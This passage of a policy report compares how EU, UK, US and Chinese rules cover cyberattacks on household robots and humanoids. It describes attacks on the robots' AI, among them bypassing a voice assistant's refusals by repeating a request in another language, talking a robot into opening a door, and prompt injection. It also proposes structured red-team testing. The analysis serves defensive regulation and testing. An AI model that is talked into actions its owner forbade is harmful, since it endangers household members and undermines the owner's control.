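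A vacuum with a camera and a voice assistant is still mainly a cleaner, so it should be in the default class. A robot dog advertised as a patrolling security camera is probably in class I, and so is a small talking robot for children. A humanoid that answers questions and fetches cups is harder to place. According to JD Supra's *New EU Regulation Clarifies Cybersecurity Rules for IoT Devices*, the core function of a virtual assistant includes going online and processing spoken or written requests in ordinary language. The humanoid does this too, but its maker could argue that its core function is physical work. If regulators agreed, the humanoid would face a less strict check than a baby monitor, even though it is strong enough to lift a baby.

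This result is odd because one of the Act's criteria for an important product is a significant risk to users' health or safety if someone manipulates it. The Commission can add categories to the list, normally with at least 12 months' notice, and humanoids strong enough to injure someone seem like good candidates.

### Reporting attacks

The Act's reporting duty already applies. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report actively exploited flaws and severe incidents to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and to a national response team. They must send a warning within 24 hours and fuller details within 72. They must then send a final report within 14 days of a fix for an exploited flaw, or within a month of the 72-hour report for an incident. They also have to inform affected users. The duty covers robots already on the market.

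Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that the reporting period starts once the maker is reasonably certain, after a first check, that an attack or severe incident has happened. Breaches of the Act can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

An attack like the one on the Ecovacs vacuums in 2024 would clearly qualify. The Shark flaw probably would not have qualified as an exploited flaw, because the Act requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor used it, and the researcher tested it only on his own vacuums. The DJI case is less clear. Access to live video from thousands of homes could well count as a severe incident, even though Azdoufal meant no harm. A severe incident doesn't have to be malicious, since the maker must state in its 24-hour warning whether it suspects a malicious or unlawful act.

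Over time, these reports could improve the sparse record of attacks on home robots. However, they will not include attacks that the maker never notices, and they go to authorities and users rather than into a public register.

### The unfinished standards

The Cyber Resilience Act sets out the results a maker must achieve and leaves most technical detail to harmonised standards. A maker that follows one of these standards gets a "presumption of conformity", so regulators treat the product as compliant unless someone shows otherwise (Help Net Security, *17 draft Cyber Resilience Act standards are open for comment*, 2026).

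The first standard for the Cyber Resilience Act came out on 18 November 2026. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* describes it as a set of general principles for managing security from design to disposal, with more than 30 standards in preparation. IBF Solutions (2026), a consultancy, lists two approved documents, EN 40000-1-1 on vocabulary and EN 40000-1-2 on principles. A published standard creates the presumption of conformity only after the EU cites it in its Official Journal, and the Commission's announcement mentions no citation.

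The 17 drafts cover particular products, including smart home assistants and connected toys. Their comment periods closed between mid-September and mid-November, although Lupa.cz's *CRA se blíží. Připraveni na něj nejsme* points out that the timetable called for finished product standards by 30 October. The assistant standard is the most likely to affect talking robots. In April, ETSI's *Cybersecurity requirements for smart home general purpose virtual assistants* (2026) was still an interim draft, with a warning to expect substantial changes.

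These drafts cover the Act's higher-risk categories, which do not include robots. For now, the maker of a default-class humanoid has to rely on general principles and its own judgement.

### Rules already in force in Europe

The EU's radio equipment rules have included cybersecurity requirements since 1 August 2025. These apply to radio equipment that can connect to the internet, including almost any home robot, and require makers to protect networks, personal data and payments. The EU cited the matching harmonised standard, EN 18031, in the Official Journal in January 2025, with restrictions. Under one of these, a device gets no presumption of conformity if the owner can choose to use it without a password.

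ETSI EN 303 645, the European consumer device standard, is voluntary. The United Kingdom based its product security law on the standard's first three groups of provisions. That law, part of the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022, has applied since 29 April 2024.

| | EN 18031 | ETSI EN 303 645 | UK law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passwords | Factory passwords unique to each device, or the owner sets one | Clause 5.1: unique to each device or chosen by the user | Unique to each product or chosen by the user |
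| Updates | A secure way to update software | Clause 5.3: secure, timely and simple updates | The maker publishes how long it will provide security updates |
| Communication | Protection against reading, altering and resending messages | Clause 5.5: best-practice cryptography | No requirement |
| Input checking | Checks on data arriving through external interfaces | Clause 5.13: checks on data from users, other software and networks | No requirement |

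The UK law also requires companies to publish a contact for reporting security flaws and to state how long they will supply updates, though it does not require them to supply any. This short list of requirements is easy to enforce but leaves large gaps. For example, the law would prohibit the Go2's fixed login password but not its shared encryption key, because the law's definition of a password excludes cryptographic keys.

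EN 18031 and the ETSI standard both address shared keys and assume that someone may be listening on the network. They are less strict about nearby devices. EN 18031 allows exceptions to access control where the place of use already restricts who can reach the equipment. That may suit a locked machine room, but in a home it could let a manufacturer treat everyone on the Wi-Fi network as trusted.

The input checks in both standards would do little about the Go2's language gap, since a polite request in Chinese is not malformed data.

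### The United States

The US has no general law like the Cyber Resilience Act. Its standards institute, NIST, published a voluntary profile for consumer devices in 2022. The profile covers secure configuration, data protection, control over who can use each interface, and software updates, but it does not mention manipulation through language. It applies to the whole product, including the companion app and any cloud service the device needs, so a maker following it would have to examine most of the places where the Go2 had flaws.

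In March 2024, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) approved the Cyber Trust Mark, a voluntary label meant to show shoppers which devices meet cybersecurity criteria based on NIST's work. UL Solutions, the company chosen to lead the programme, withdrew in December 2025, before labelled products reached shoppers.

The FCC took a much more forceful step on 28 July 2026, when it added foreign-produced mobile robots to its Covered List of equipment that it considers a national security risk. New models on the list generally can't get the authorisation they need for import or sale. Mondaq's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices To The Covered List* defines a covered robot as one that moves on the ground, works at a distance from its operator, weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg) with its dock, and has a sensor, a network connection and control software. National Law Review's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced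 Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* notes that this includes ordinary robot vacuums and lawnmowers.

A robot counts as foreign-produced unless it is made in the US and domestic parts account for more than 65% of the cost of its components. That threshold rises to 75% in 2029. These criteria don't cover security, so an American robot with one password for the whole fleet could still get authorisation, while a foreign one with excellent protection would need special approval from the Department of War.

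The FCC rule does address an adversary that device standards tend to leave out, the maker itself or a government that can give it orders. It is reasonable to consider who controls a robot's updates, but a foreign factory is weak evidence of a hostile maker. Domestic production would not have prevented any of the security flaws cited as evidence for the decision. According to The Hacker News' *FCC Blocks New Foreign-Produced Robots and Power Inverters Over Cyber Risks* (2026), that evidence included a remote-control flaw in the Unitree Go1, a researcher's access to thousands of household robots, and UniPwn.

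Models that were already authorised can stay on sale, and people may keep the robots they own. A waiver lets makers keep patching authorised models until at least 1 January 2029. If the FCC then let the waiver lapse, a rule meant to improve security could make it harder to patch robots still in people's homes.

### China

China has approved its first six national standards for humanoid robots, which take effect on 1 April 2027. Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026) lists their subjects as a general framework, perception, planning, motion control, object manipulation, and simulation testing. None of the six is devoted to cybersecurity. The standards recommend a top speed of 0.5 metres per second near people, which would also limit what an intruder could do if the robot enforced it separately from its main computer. The article, based on an interview with one of the drafters, describes no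 test in which somebody tries to mislead the robot.

Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026) lists the perception standard as GB/T 48317.2—2026. GB/T marks a recommended standard, so manufacturers don't have to follow it unless another rule or a contract requires it.

China may later set security standards for humanoid robots. Xinhua's *China releases national standard system for humanoid robotics and embodied AI* (2026) describes a national plan for humanoid standards, with "safety and ethics" as one of its six parts. A draft guideline from August proposes at least 100 important standards by 2028, including some on safety governance. It would also give each humanoid a unique identifier, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). The identifier could help a maker or regulator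 trace robots for a recall, but a robot would still need a secret key to prove its identity.

### What each instrument assumes

None of these instruments contains all of Huang and colleagues' assumptions, but several in effect include the assumption of a hostile network, because they require protections that make sense only if the maker expects one.

| Instrument | Hostile network | Untrusted local device | Manipulation through language |
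|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Yes in effect, where the risk assessment finds it relevant | Usually, through access control | Only if the maker's risk assessment identifies it |
| Radio equipment rules with EN 18031 | Yes in effect | Partly, with exceptions for restricted places | No |
| ETSI EN 303 645 | Yes in effect | Partly, through logins and input checks | No |
| UK product security law | No | Only through its password rule | No |
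| NIST consumer profile (voluntary) | Largely | Largely, through control of interfaces | No |
| FCC Covered List | No | No | No |
| China's first six humanoid standards | Not among their subjects | Not among their subjects | Not among their subjects |

### The Go2's flaws under the Act

If Unitree put a new batch of Go2s on the EU market in January 2028 with the shared key still in place, the robots would fail the requirement to have no known exploitable flaw, because this one has been public since 2025. They would also fail to protect the Wi-Fi password and the set-up commands. The Act's requirements are technology-neutral, so it does not explicitly require a separate key for each robot. Unitree could choose another method, as long as it still protected every other robot after somebody had taken one apart.

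For robots from this batch already in people's homes, Unitree would have to supply a free update without delay and tell owners about it. Once the update was available, it would also have to publish a description of the flaw. If no update could solve the problem, it might have to withdraw or recall the robots. For Go2s that reached the market before 11 December 2027, Unitree only has to report attacks and severe incidents and inform users, unless it substantially modifies the robots.

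The Act is much less clear about the voice assistant's answers in Chinese. If the assistant can only talk, insults and unsafe conversation are arguably a defect in the product's behaviour rather than a cybersecurity flaw. If it can also move the robot, a stranger who talks it into a forbidden action has made it carry out a command the user did not authorise, so the requirements on access and on protecting commands should apply. These requirements fit less well if the speaker is the owner or the owner's teenage son, because the Act protects commands against changes the *user* hasn't authorised.

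Unitree would therefore have to include the language gap in its risk assessment if the assistant can affect anything that needs protection. Chinese speakers live throughout the EU, and Unitree is a Chinese company, so it could hardly call their use of the robot unforeseeable. Unitree could sensibly test refusals in the languages its customers speak and keep the assistant from authorising movements by itself, though the Act names neither measure. The Act requires instructions to be in a language that users easily understand, but it doesn't require the robot's safeguards to work in that language.

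The recitals mention attacks on AI more directly, but only for products that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk. Their makers should consider attempts to alter the system's behaviour, including "adversarial attacks". A household robot may not be in that class.

### Open assessment or fixed assumptions

Regulators have good reasons to leave the threat model open. The same Act covers password managers, door locks and robot dogs, and assumptions that suit one may not suit another. Even identical products can face different dangers. Sorena, a compliance website, reports that the Commission's published answers call for a threat model that fits the product's intended purpose and may differ between a home and critical infrastructure. Leaving the threat model open also lets manufacturers account for new attacks. A law written in 2019 would hardly have covered jailbreaks, and one written today might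 require expensive tests for a language gap that later disappears.

The maker decides what to assume, and in the default class it also checks its own compliance. A recital of the Act allows a maker that cannot apply a requirement to reduce the risk another way, for instance by limiting the product to "trusted environments" or by warning users. A robot company could be tempted to declare the home Wi-Fi trusted. An inspector could object that guests and infected laptops on the network are foreseeable, but only after obtaining the risk assessment, which goes into technical files that the maker doesn't have to publish. Buyers receive a description of the product's intended purpose and of foreseeable circumstances that could create significant risks, but this may not tell them what the maker left out.

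Fixed assumptions make such omissions harder. If a rule states that an attacker may be on the local network, a tester can connect a laptop and see what the robot accepts. But fixed rules can also leave gaps. The UK's precise rule on passwords, for example, doesn't cover a shared key that does the same kind of damage.

A harmonised standard for mobile robots could combine a common minimum with each maker's own risk assessment. The minimum would list threats that every robot has to withstand, including a hostile device on the home network, a stranger within radio range and a person who tries the same request in several languages. The maker would still have to assess dangers specific to its own robot, such as the height at which a window-cleaning robot works. Because harmonised standards are voluntary, a maker could depart from the minimum if it explained why and showed that its robot was equally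 well protected. The EU could do this without rewriting the Act.

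## Safety standards for robots and machinery

Cybersecurity rules deal mainly with who can get into a robot, while machinery law covers how hard the robot may push someone and what must happen when that person presses stop. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, combines the two, with safety requirements that expressly address attacks by people who want the machine to do harm. It applies from 20 January 2027, replaces a 2006 directive and covers most machines with powered moving parts.

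### Corruption and malicious third parties

Section 1.1.9 of the Regulation's Annex III requires "protection against corruption", where corruption means any change to software, data or hardware that could make the machine unsafe. A device that is connected to the machine or communicates with it remotely must not cause a hazardous situation. The maker must identify the software and data that safety depends on and protect them against accidental and deliberate changes. The machine must record evidence of any intervention in its software or settings, whether legitimate or not.

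This comes close to Huang and colleagues' "untrusted local devices", and on a plain reading it goes further, because a maker's cloud server is also a remote device that communicates with the robot. If an intruder on the server can drive a mower over somebody, the connection has led to a hazardous situation, however good the encryption was.

Section 1.2.1 requires control systems to withstand, where the circumstances and risks call for it, "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that lead to a hazardous situation. Neither the robot nor its operator may change settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while the robot is learning. A robot that learns must stay within its defined task and movement space. After a stop command, nothing may prevent the robot from stopping.

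The Regulation also covers jamming, because it requires that losing the network connection not cause danger. If a humanoid carrying a pan of soup loses its signal, it must not drop the pan or start moving unexpectedly. After a normal stop, the machine has to cut power to the motors concerned, which would topple a two-legged robot. But the Regulation allows the power to stay on where operation requires it, as long as the machine monitors and maintains the stop. A humanoid's maker will probably rely on that exception, and will then have to show that the balancing software is dependable.

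The words "reasonably foreseeable" limit which attackers a maker has to consider, but the Regulation doesn't define the limit. A maker could hardly call an attack unforeseeable after researchers had published it and carried it out with ordinary equipment. "Third parties" is harder to interpret, because the owner's teenage son may count as a user instead. A separate rule on "reasonably foreseeable misuse" should cover him. It applies to uses that the instructions do not intend but that may result from predictable human behaviour, such as trying a request in Welsh after the robot refuses it in English.

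Manufacturers must enable a log of interventions and safety software versions for five years after each upload. For robots that learn, they must also keep data on safety-related decisions for one year. These records would partly fill the gap in accident evidence that Nagaraja and colleagues found in their own design. But the logs are only for authorities to check compliance, and these provisions don't give an injured visitor the right to see them.

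### Which home robots the Regulation covers

The Regulation defines a hazard as a potential source of injury or damage to health, so these two sections usually do not cover an intruder who only watches a family through the robot's camera. The family has to rely on the cybersecurity rules instead.

The Regulation also excludes household appliances intended for domestic use if EU law on low-voltage or radio equipment already covers them. A Wi-Fi robot vacuum almost certainly meets that description. Most home robots will therefore fall outside the Regulation, though they are also the least able to injure people.

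Robot lawnmowers appear to be covered by the EU Machinery Regulation. Garden machinery makers are among those who asked for it to be delayed, and the European Commission's machinery experts discuss lawnmower standards at their meetings. If a mower like Yarbo's goes on sale in the EU after 20 January 2027, a stranger should not be able to make it run someone over.

A household humanoid is difficult to classify because a company that sells one for tidying and laundry could argue that it is a household appliance. If regulators agreed, the strongest machine in the home would be exempt from the requirement to withstand malicious third parties, while a hedge trimmer would still have to meet it. Regulators could reasonably reply that an appliance normally does one job, whereas a humanoid can do almost anything a person's hands can do. The Commission could clarify the classification in its guide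 to the Regulation, which is not binding but which inspectors will presumably consult.

Makers of robot dogs and humanoids may try to rely on two other exclusions. The Regulation doesn't apply to machines specially designed for military or police purposes, or to those specially designed for research and temporary use in laboratories. A standard Go2 isn't specially designed for police purposes, even if a police force buys one. Unitree would also struggle to show that its EDU robots are specially designed for temporary laboratory use, since it sells them from a catalogue to schools and universities.

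### The request for a delay

In January 2026 the farm machinery association CEMA and four other European associations of machinery makers, including makers of construction and garden equipment, asked the Commission to postpone the cybersecurity requirements to 11 December 2027, when most of the Cyber Resilience Act starts to apply. Their *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions* (2026) argued that the harmonised standards would arrive too late to use, that nobody knew what inspectors would expect from the logs, and that companies would have to go through two rounds of compliance in less than 11 months.

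They put the cost at more than €1 million for each platform (a basic design that several products share), nearly all of it to pay six people for two years. Some makers expected the duplication to add €5 million in costs, but the request describes 70% of those costs as generic and unavoidable, so a delay might only have postponed much of the spending.

The request would also have changed less than its title suggests. In section 1.2.1, it names only point (f), on logs. The duty to withstand malicious attempts is in point (a) and would have applied from January 2027 anyway.

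ETUC, the European trade union confederation, had opposed an earlier version of the request. It argued that companies had known about these requirements for years, and that those that had not acted would probably not act if given more time. It added that buyers could not tell protected machines from unprotected ones sold during the delay. The earlier version asked for at least 24 more months before independent assessors had to check AI that performs safety functions. IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* notes that the associations later dropped this demand without giving a reason.

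The associations do not seem to have got their delay. In April, the Commission said it foresaw no delay, according to the draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026). It was still following negotiations on two packages of amendments, and a manufacturers' representative suggested having a "Plan B". The package on AI became law in July and amended the Machinery Regulation, but accounts published afterwards still give 20 January 2027 as the regulation's starting date and mention no exception for cybersecurity.

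### EN 50742

Makers will want a standard that turns these short requirements into engineering steps. CENELEC, the European body for electrical standards, began writing one, EN 50742, in 2024. The Commission's minutes give October 2026 as the target for publication. On 5 October, IBF Solutions' *Planned standard for protection against corruption* reported that national standards bodies were still voting on the final draft. The standard was still unpublished, so it was not yet harmonised. Even a quick citation in the Official Journal would leave makers little time before January.

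KANBrief's *Combating vulnerabilities with standards* (2025), by two German safety specialists, describes the method standards writers now favour. An engineer first lists the dangers of a machine with no protective measures, then chooses the measures, and finally protects them against corruption. For a robot mower, the dangers are its blades and weight, and one measure is an emergency stop, which must be protected so that a stranger cannot re-arm the mower from another country. Germany's Institute for Occupational Safety and Health examined a range of machine controls and found that in many cases someone could corrupt the emergency stop remotely "with surprising ease".

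EN 50742 assigns each safety function a level from 0 to 3. The level depends on how exposed the machine is, how capable the attacker is and how much time they have. Level 0 is for completely isolated networks, and level 3 is for functions where a successful attack is highly likely.

Suppose a humanoid's force limit is a setting on its main computer, which is connected to the internet. An attacker can buy the same model and study it for months, so the limit would probably need a high level of protection. If the maker moves the limit to a separate safety controller with no wireless connection, it is less exposed and a lower level may be enough. The method therefore gives makers a reason to separate the safety controller from everything else.

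Makers that already follow IEC 62443, a series of security standards for industrial control systems, may use it instead of EN 50742's own method. EN 50742's worked examples include a packaging machine and a radio-controlled loading crane. Trained staff operate both, whereas a robot in a home or public space may take spoken commands from untrained people, including children.

A more basic limit is that EN 50742 protects only the safety functions that a maker has already identified. If the maker never decided that its humanoid must keep boiling water away from children, the standard has no such function to protect. EVS's *Safety of machinery* (2025), the Estonian standards body's entry for an earlier draft, says that the standard covers malicious actions by third parties but not the safety of control systems in general.

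### Standards for particular robots

Standards for particular kinds of robot could tell makers which safety functions they need. But the standards for home robots mostly cover accidents, and most of those that address attackers are for factories.

ISO 10218 covers industrial robots and the installations around them. The 2025 editions include cybersecurity, but only as far as it affects the robot's safety. The standard does not apply to consumer products or to service robots that the public can reach, so it does not cover a home humanoid.

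ISO 13482, from 2014, is a better match because it covers personal care robots, including mobile servants that fetch and carry, devices that help people move, and machines that carry a person. Its requirements address faults, unsafe contact and foreseeable mistakes, but it doesn't require a robot to resist an attacker. ISO's revision extends the scope to service robots in general, which would include many of the machines in hotels and shops.

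ISO 25785-1 is a standard under development for robots that keep their balance through active control, whether on legs or wheels. It could give makers an agreed way to judge whether a humanoid stops safely, but it covers industrial mobile robots. A stop that is acceptable in a warehouse may be unsafe beside a toddler.

In North America, UL 3300 covers service, communication, information, education and entertainment robots in homes and businesses. It focuses on fire, electric shock and injury, while UL covers cybersecurity mainly in separate standards.

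IEC TS 63074 (2023) covers the security of safety controls in any machine. It explains how to apply IEC 62443 to attacks that could disable a safety function, such as a change to the program that limits an arm's speed. This is directly useful to designers of humanoid safety controllers. However, it is a technical specification, which has less standing than a full international standard, and it does not cover who may give a household robot orders.

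Following any of these documents does not automatically prove that a robot meets the Machinery Regulation. The Commission and the European standards bodies have been checking about 670 standards from the old directive against the new requirements. The April minutes record concern that existing standards only partly cover cybersecurity and AI, and the Commission plans to restrict their use as proof of compliance where necessary.

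### AI rules that reach robots

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is one of the few legal texts that describe attacks on a model itself. It requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, developers must guard against poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err. The misleading signs that Burbano and colleagues showed to drones would be an example of the latter.

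Few home robots will count as high-risk, however. A UK government memorandum included in *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026), from Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy, sets out two conditions that machinery must meet. The AI must be a safety component, meaning that its purpose is to reduce danger or that its failure could endanger people or property. The machine must also be a type that the Machinery Regulation subjects to independent assessment, even if the maker can avoid the assessment by following harmonised standards.

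The list of such machines includes those with learning systems that perform safety functions. A humanoid that uses a trained vision system to detect people and stop its arms might therefore qualify. The language model that decides how to fetch a cup probably would not qualify the robot by itself. According to a recital in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the July amendment, AI that serves only user assistance, automation or convenience has no safety function.

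A well-designed robot may fall outside the high-risk rules altogether. If its maker puts a safety controller with fixed rules between the language model and the motors, the robot may contain no AI with a safety function. Exempting it is reasonable for injuries, because the controller limits the robot's force whatever the model does, but less reasonable for unauthorized entry, because a force limit would not stop a delivery driver from talking the robot into opening the door.

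The July amendment also means that Article 15 will no longer apply directly to high-risk AI in machines. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply from 2 August 2028. *Digital Omnibus on AI* puts the delay to the high-risk rules at 12 months for AI in other regulated products and 16 months for the uses that the AI Act lists separately. The rules will now apply to those products from 2 August 2028 and to the listed uses from 2 December 2027. A reception robot that identifies passers-by from their faces could fall under the December 2027 date.

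The change was meant to spare makers two overlapping sets of rules. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* calls the move concerning, because AI increasingly does what mechanical safeguards or human judgement used to do. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) is more neutral and says the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. Until then, makers may use standards written for the AI Act to show that their machines comply. The UK government thinks relatively few machines currently meet the high-risk conditions.

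ETSI EN 304 223, a voluntary standard, comes closer to addressing the language problem. It sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems from design to retirement. It includes prompt injection among the threats and calls for systems that withstand adversarial attacks and unexpected inputs. But it covers AI of every kind, from chatbots to fraud detection, so it doesn't specify which movements a robot maker should block when those defences fail.

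### Coverage of each assumption

The table covers the four assumptions and the intruder in the maker's cloud or the main computer. Here, "adversarial environments" means only surroundings that someone has arranged to mislead the robot. A threat is marked "Required" if the text describes it or a specific protection against it, and "Implied" if more general wording should cover it.

| Assumption | Machinery Regulation, Annex III (injury only) | AI Act, Article 15 (high-risk only), and ETSI EN 304 223 | Cyber Resilience Act, Annex I, Part I | EN 18031 and ETSI EN 303 645 | ISO, IEC and UL robot and machine standards |
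|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile network | Required: 1.1.9, 1.2.1(a), 1.2.6 | Implied: Article 15(5) | Implied: 2(e), 2(f) | Implied: secure communication rules; ETSI 5.5 | Implied for safety functions: ISO 10218, IEC TS 63074 |
| Untrusted local device | Required: 1.1.9 | Implied: Article 15(5) | Implied: 2(d), 2(j) | Implied, with exceptions: access control rules; ETSI 5.1, 5.13 | Implied for safety functions: ISO 10218, IEC TS 63074 |
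| Manipulation through language | Implied: 1.1.2(c), 1.2.1(a) | Implied: Article 15(5); ETSI covers prompt injection | Implied at most: 2(d), 2(f) | Absent | Absent |
| Misleading surroundings | Implied: 1.2.1(a) | Required where appropriate: Article 15(5) | Implied at most, through the risk assessment | Absent | Absent |
| Intruder in the cloud or main computer | Required for the cloud: 1.1.9; implied for the computer: 1.2.1(a) | Implied: Article 15(5) | Implied: 2(k) | Implied for altered software: ETSI 5.7 | Implied for safety functions: IEC TS 63074 |

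The UK, US and Chinese instruments compared earlier would add nothing beyond the first two rows.

The laws in the table cover manipulation through language less than any other threat. None of them requires a robot's safeguards to work equally well in every language it understands, or the robot to check whether the person speaking is authorised to give a particular order. A maker has to infer both duties from wording about misuse, unauthorised access or malicious third parties.

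This is partly because most of the rules are about interference, such as a changed file or a forged message, which an engineer can check for. Neither a machinery engineer nor a network engineer would normally look for a request like the delivery driver's, which alters nothing and is dangerous only because of who makes it.

### Why the gaps remain

Standards writers have reasons for leaving such problems out. The two specialists in KANBrief write that the hard part is agreeing on how much risk society will accept and developing practical tests. EN 50742 has to suit everything from cordless screwdrivers to lifting platforms, and a rule about jailbreaks would not apply to a screwdriver. A language test would also be difficult to write, because standards writers would have to decide which languages to use, how many attempts to allow and what counts as a failure. A maker might also replace the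 model a month after the robot passed.

Standards committees and lawmakers also want to avoid duplicating each other's work. A machinery committee can reasonably leave manipulation of a model to AI law, and lawmakers can reasonably leave a household robot's convenience functions out of the high-risk rules. When both do so, only the maker's own risk assessment is left to cover the delivery driver.

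The gap may persist because accident records are missing. When the Commission considers whether to add a type of machine to the list for stricter assessment, it must consider past harm, including at least four years of accident data. Its current study relies on workplace accidents. The Commission told its expert group that it had tried to include accidents elsewhere, but that the data in the European Injury Database were not compatible. Injuries from household robots could therefore be missing from the evidence the Commission uses to decide whether those robots need stricter assessment.

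Critics reply that leaving a problem to another law works only if that law deals with it. ETUC, for example, says the Cyber Resilience Act does not fully cover protection against corruption. The Machinery Regulation also lets the Commission act before many people are hurt. The Commission can put a machine with a serious inherent risk on the strictest list if harmonised standards are missing, or if existing risk assessment methods are uncertain for a new technology. Humanoids in homes seem to meet both conditions.

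Because language is hard to test, a standard could instead test what the robot does. An assessor could give a robot an owner's rules, then spend a fixed number of hours trying to make it break them, using speech and written signs in the languages of the countries where it is sold. Only forbidden actions would count, such as opening the door or carrying the hot pan, so nobody would have to judge whether a sentence was a jailbreak. The assessor would have to repeat the test after a major change of model. A pass would not prove that no wording could make the robot break its rules, but it would give buyers more assurance than the present rules do.
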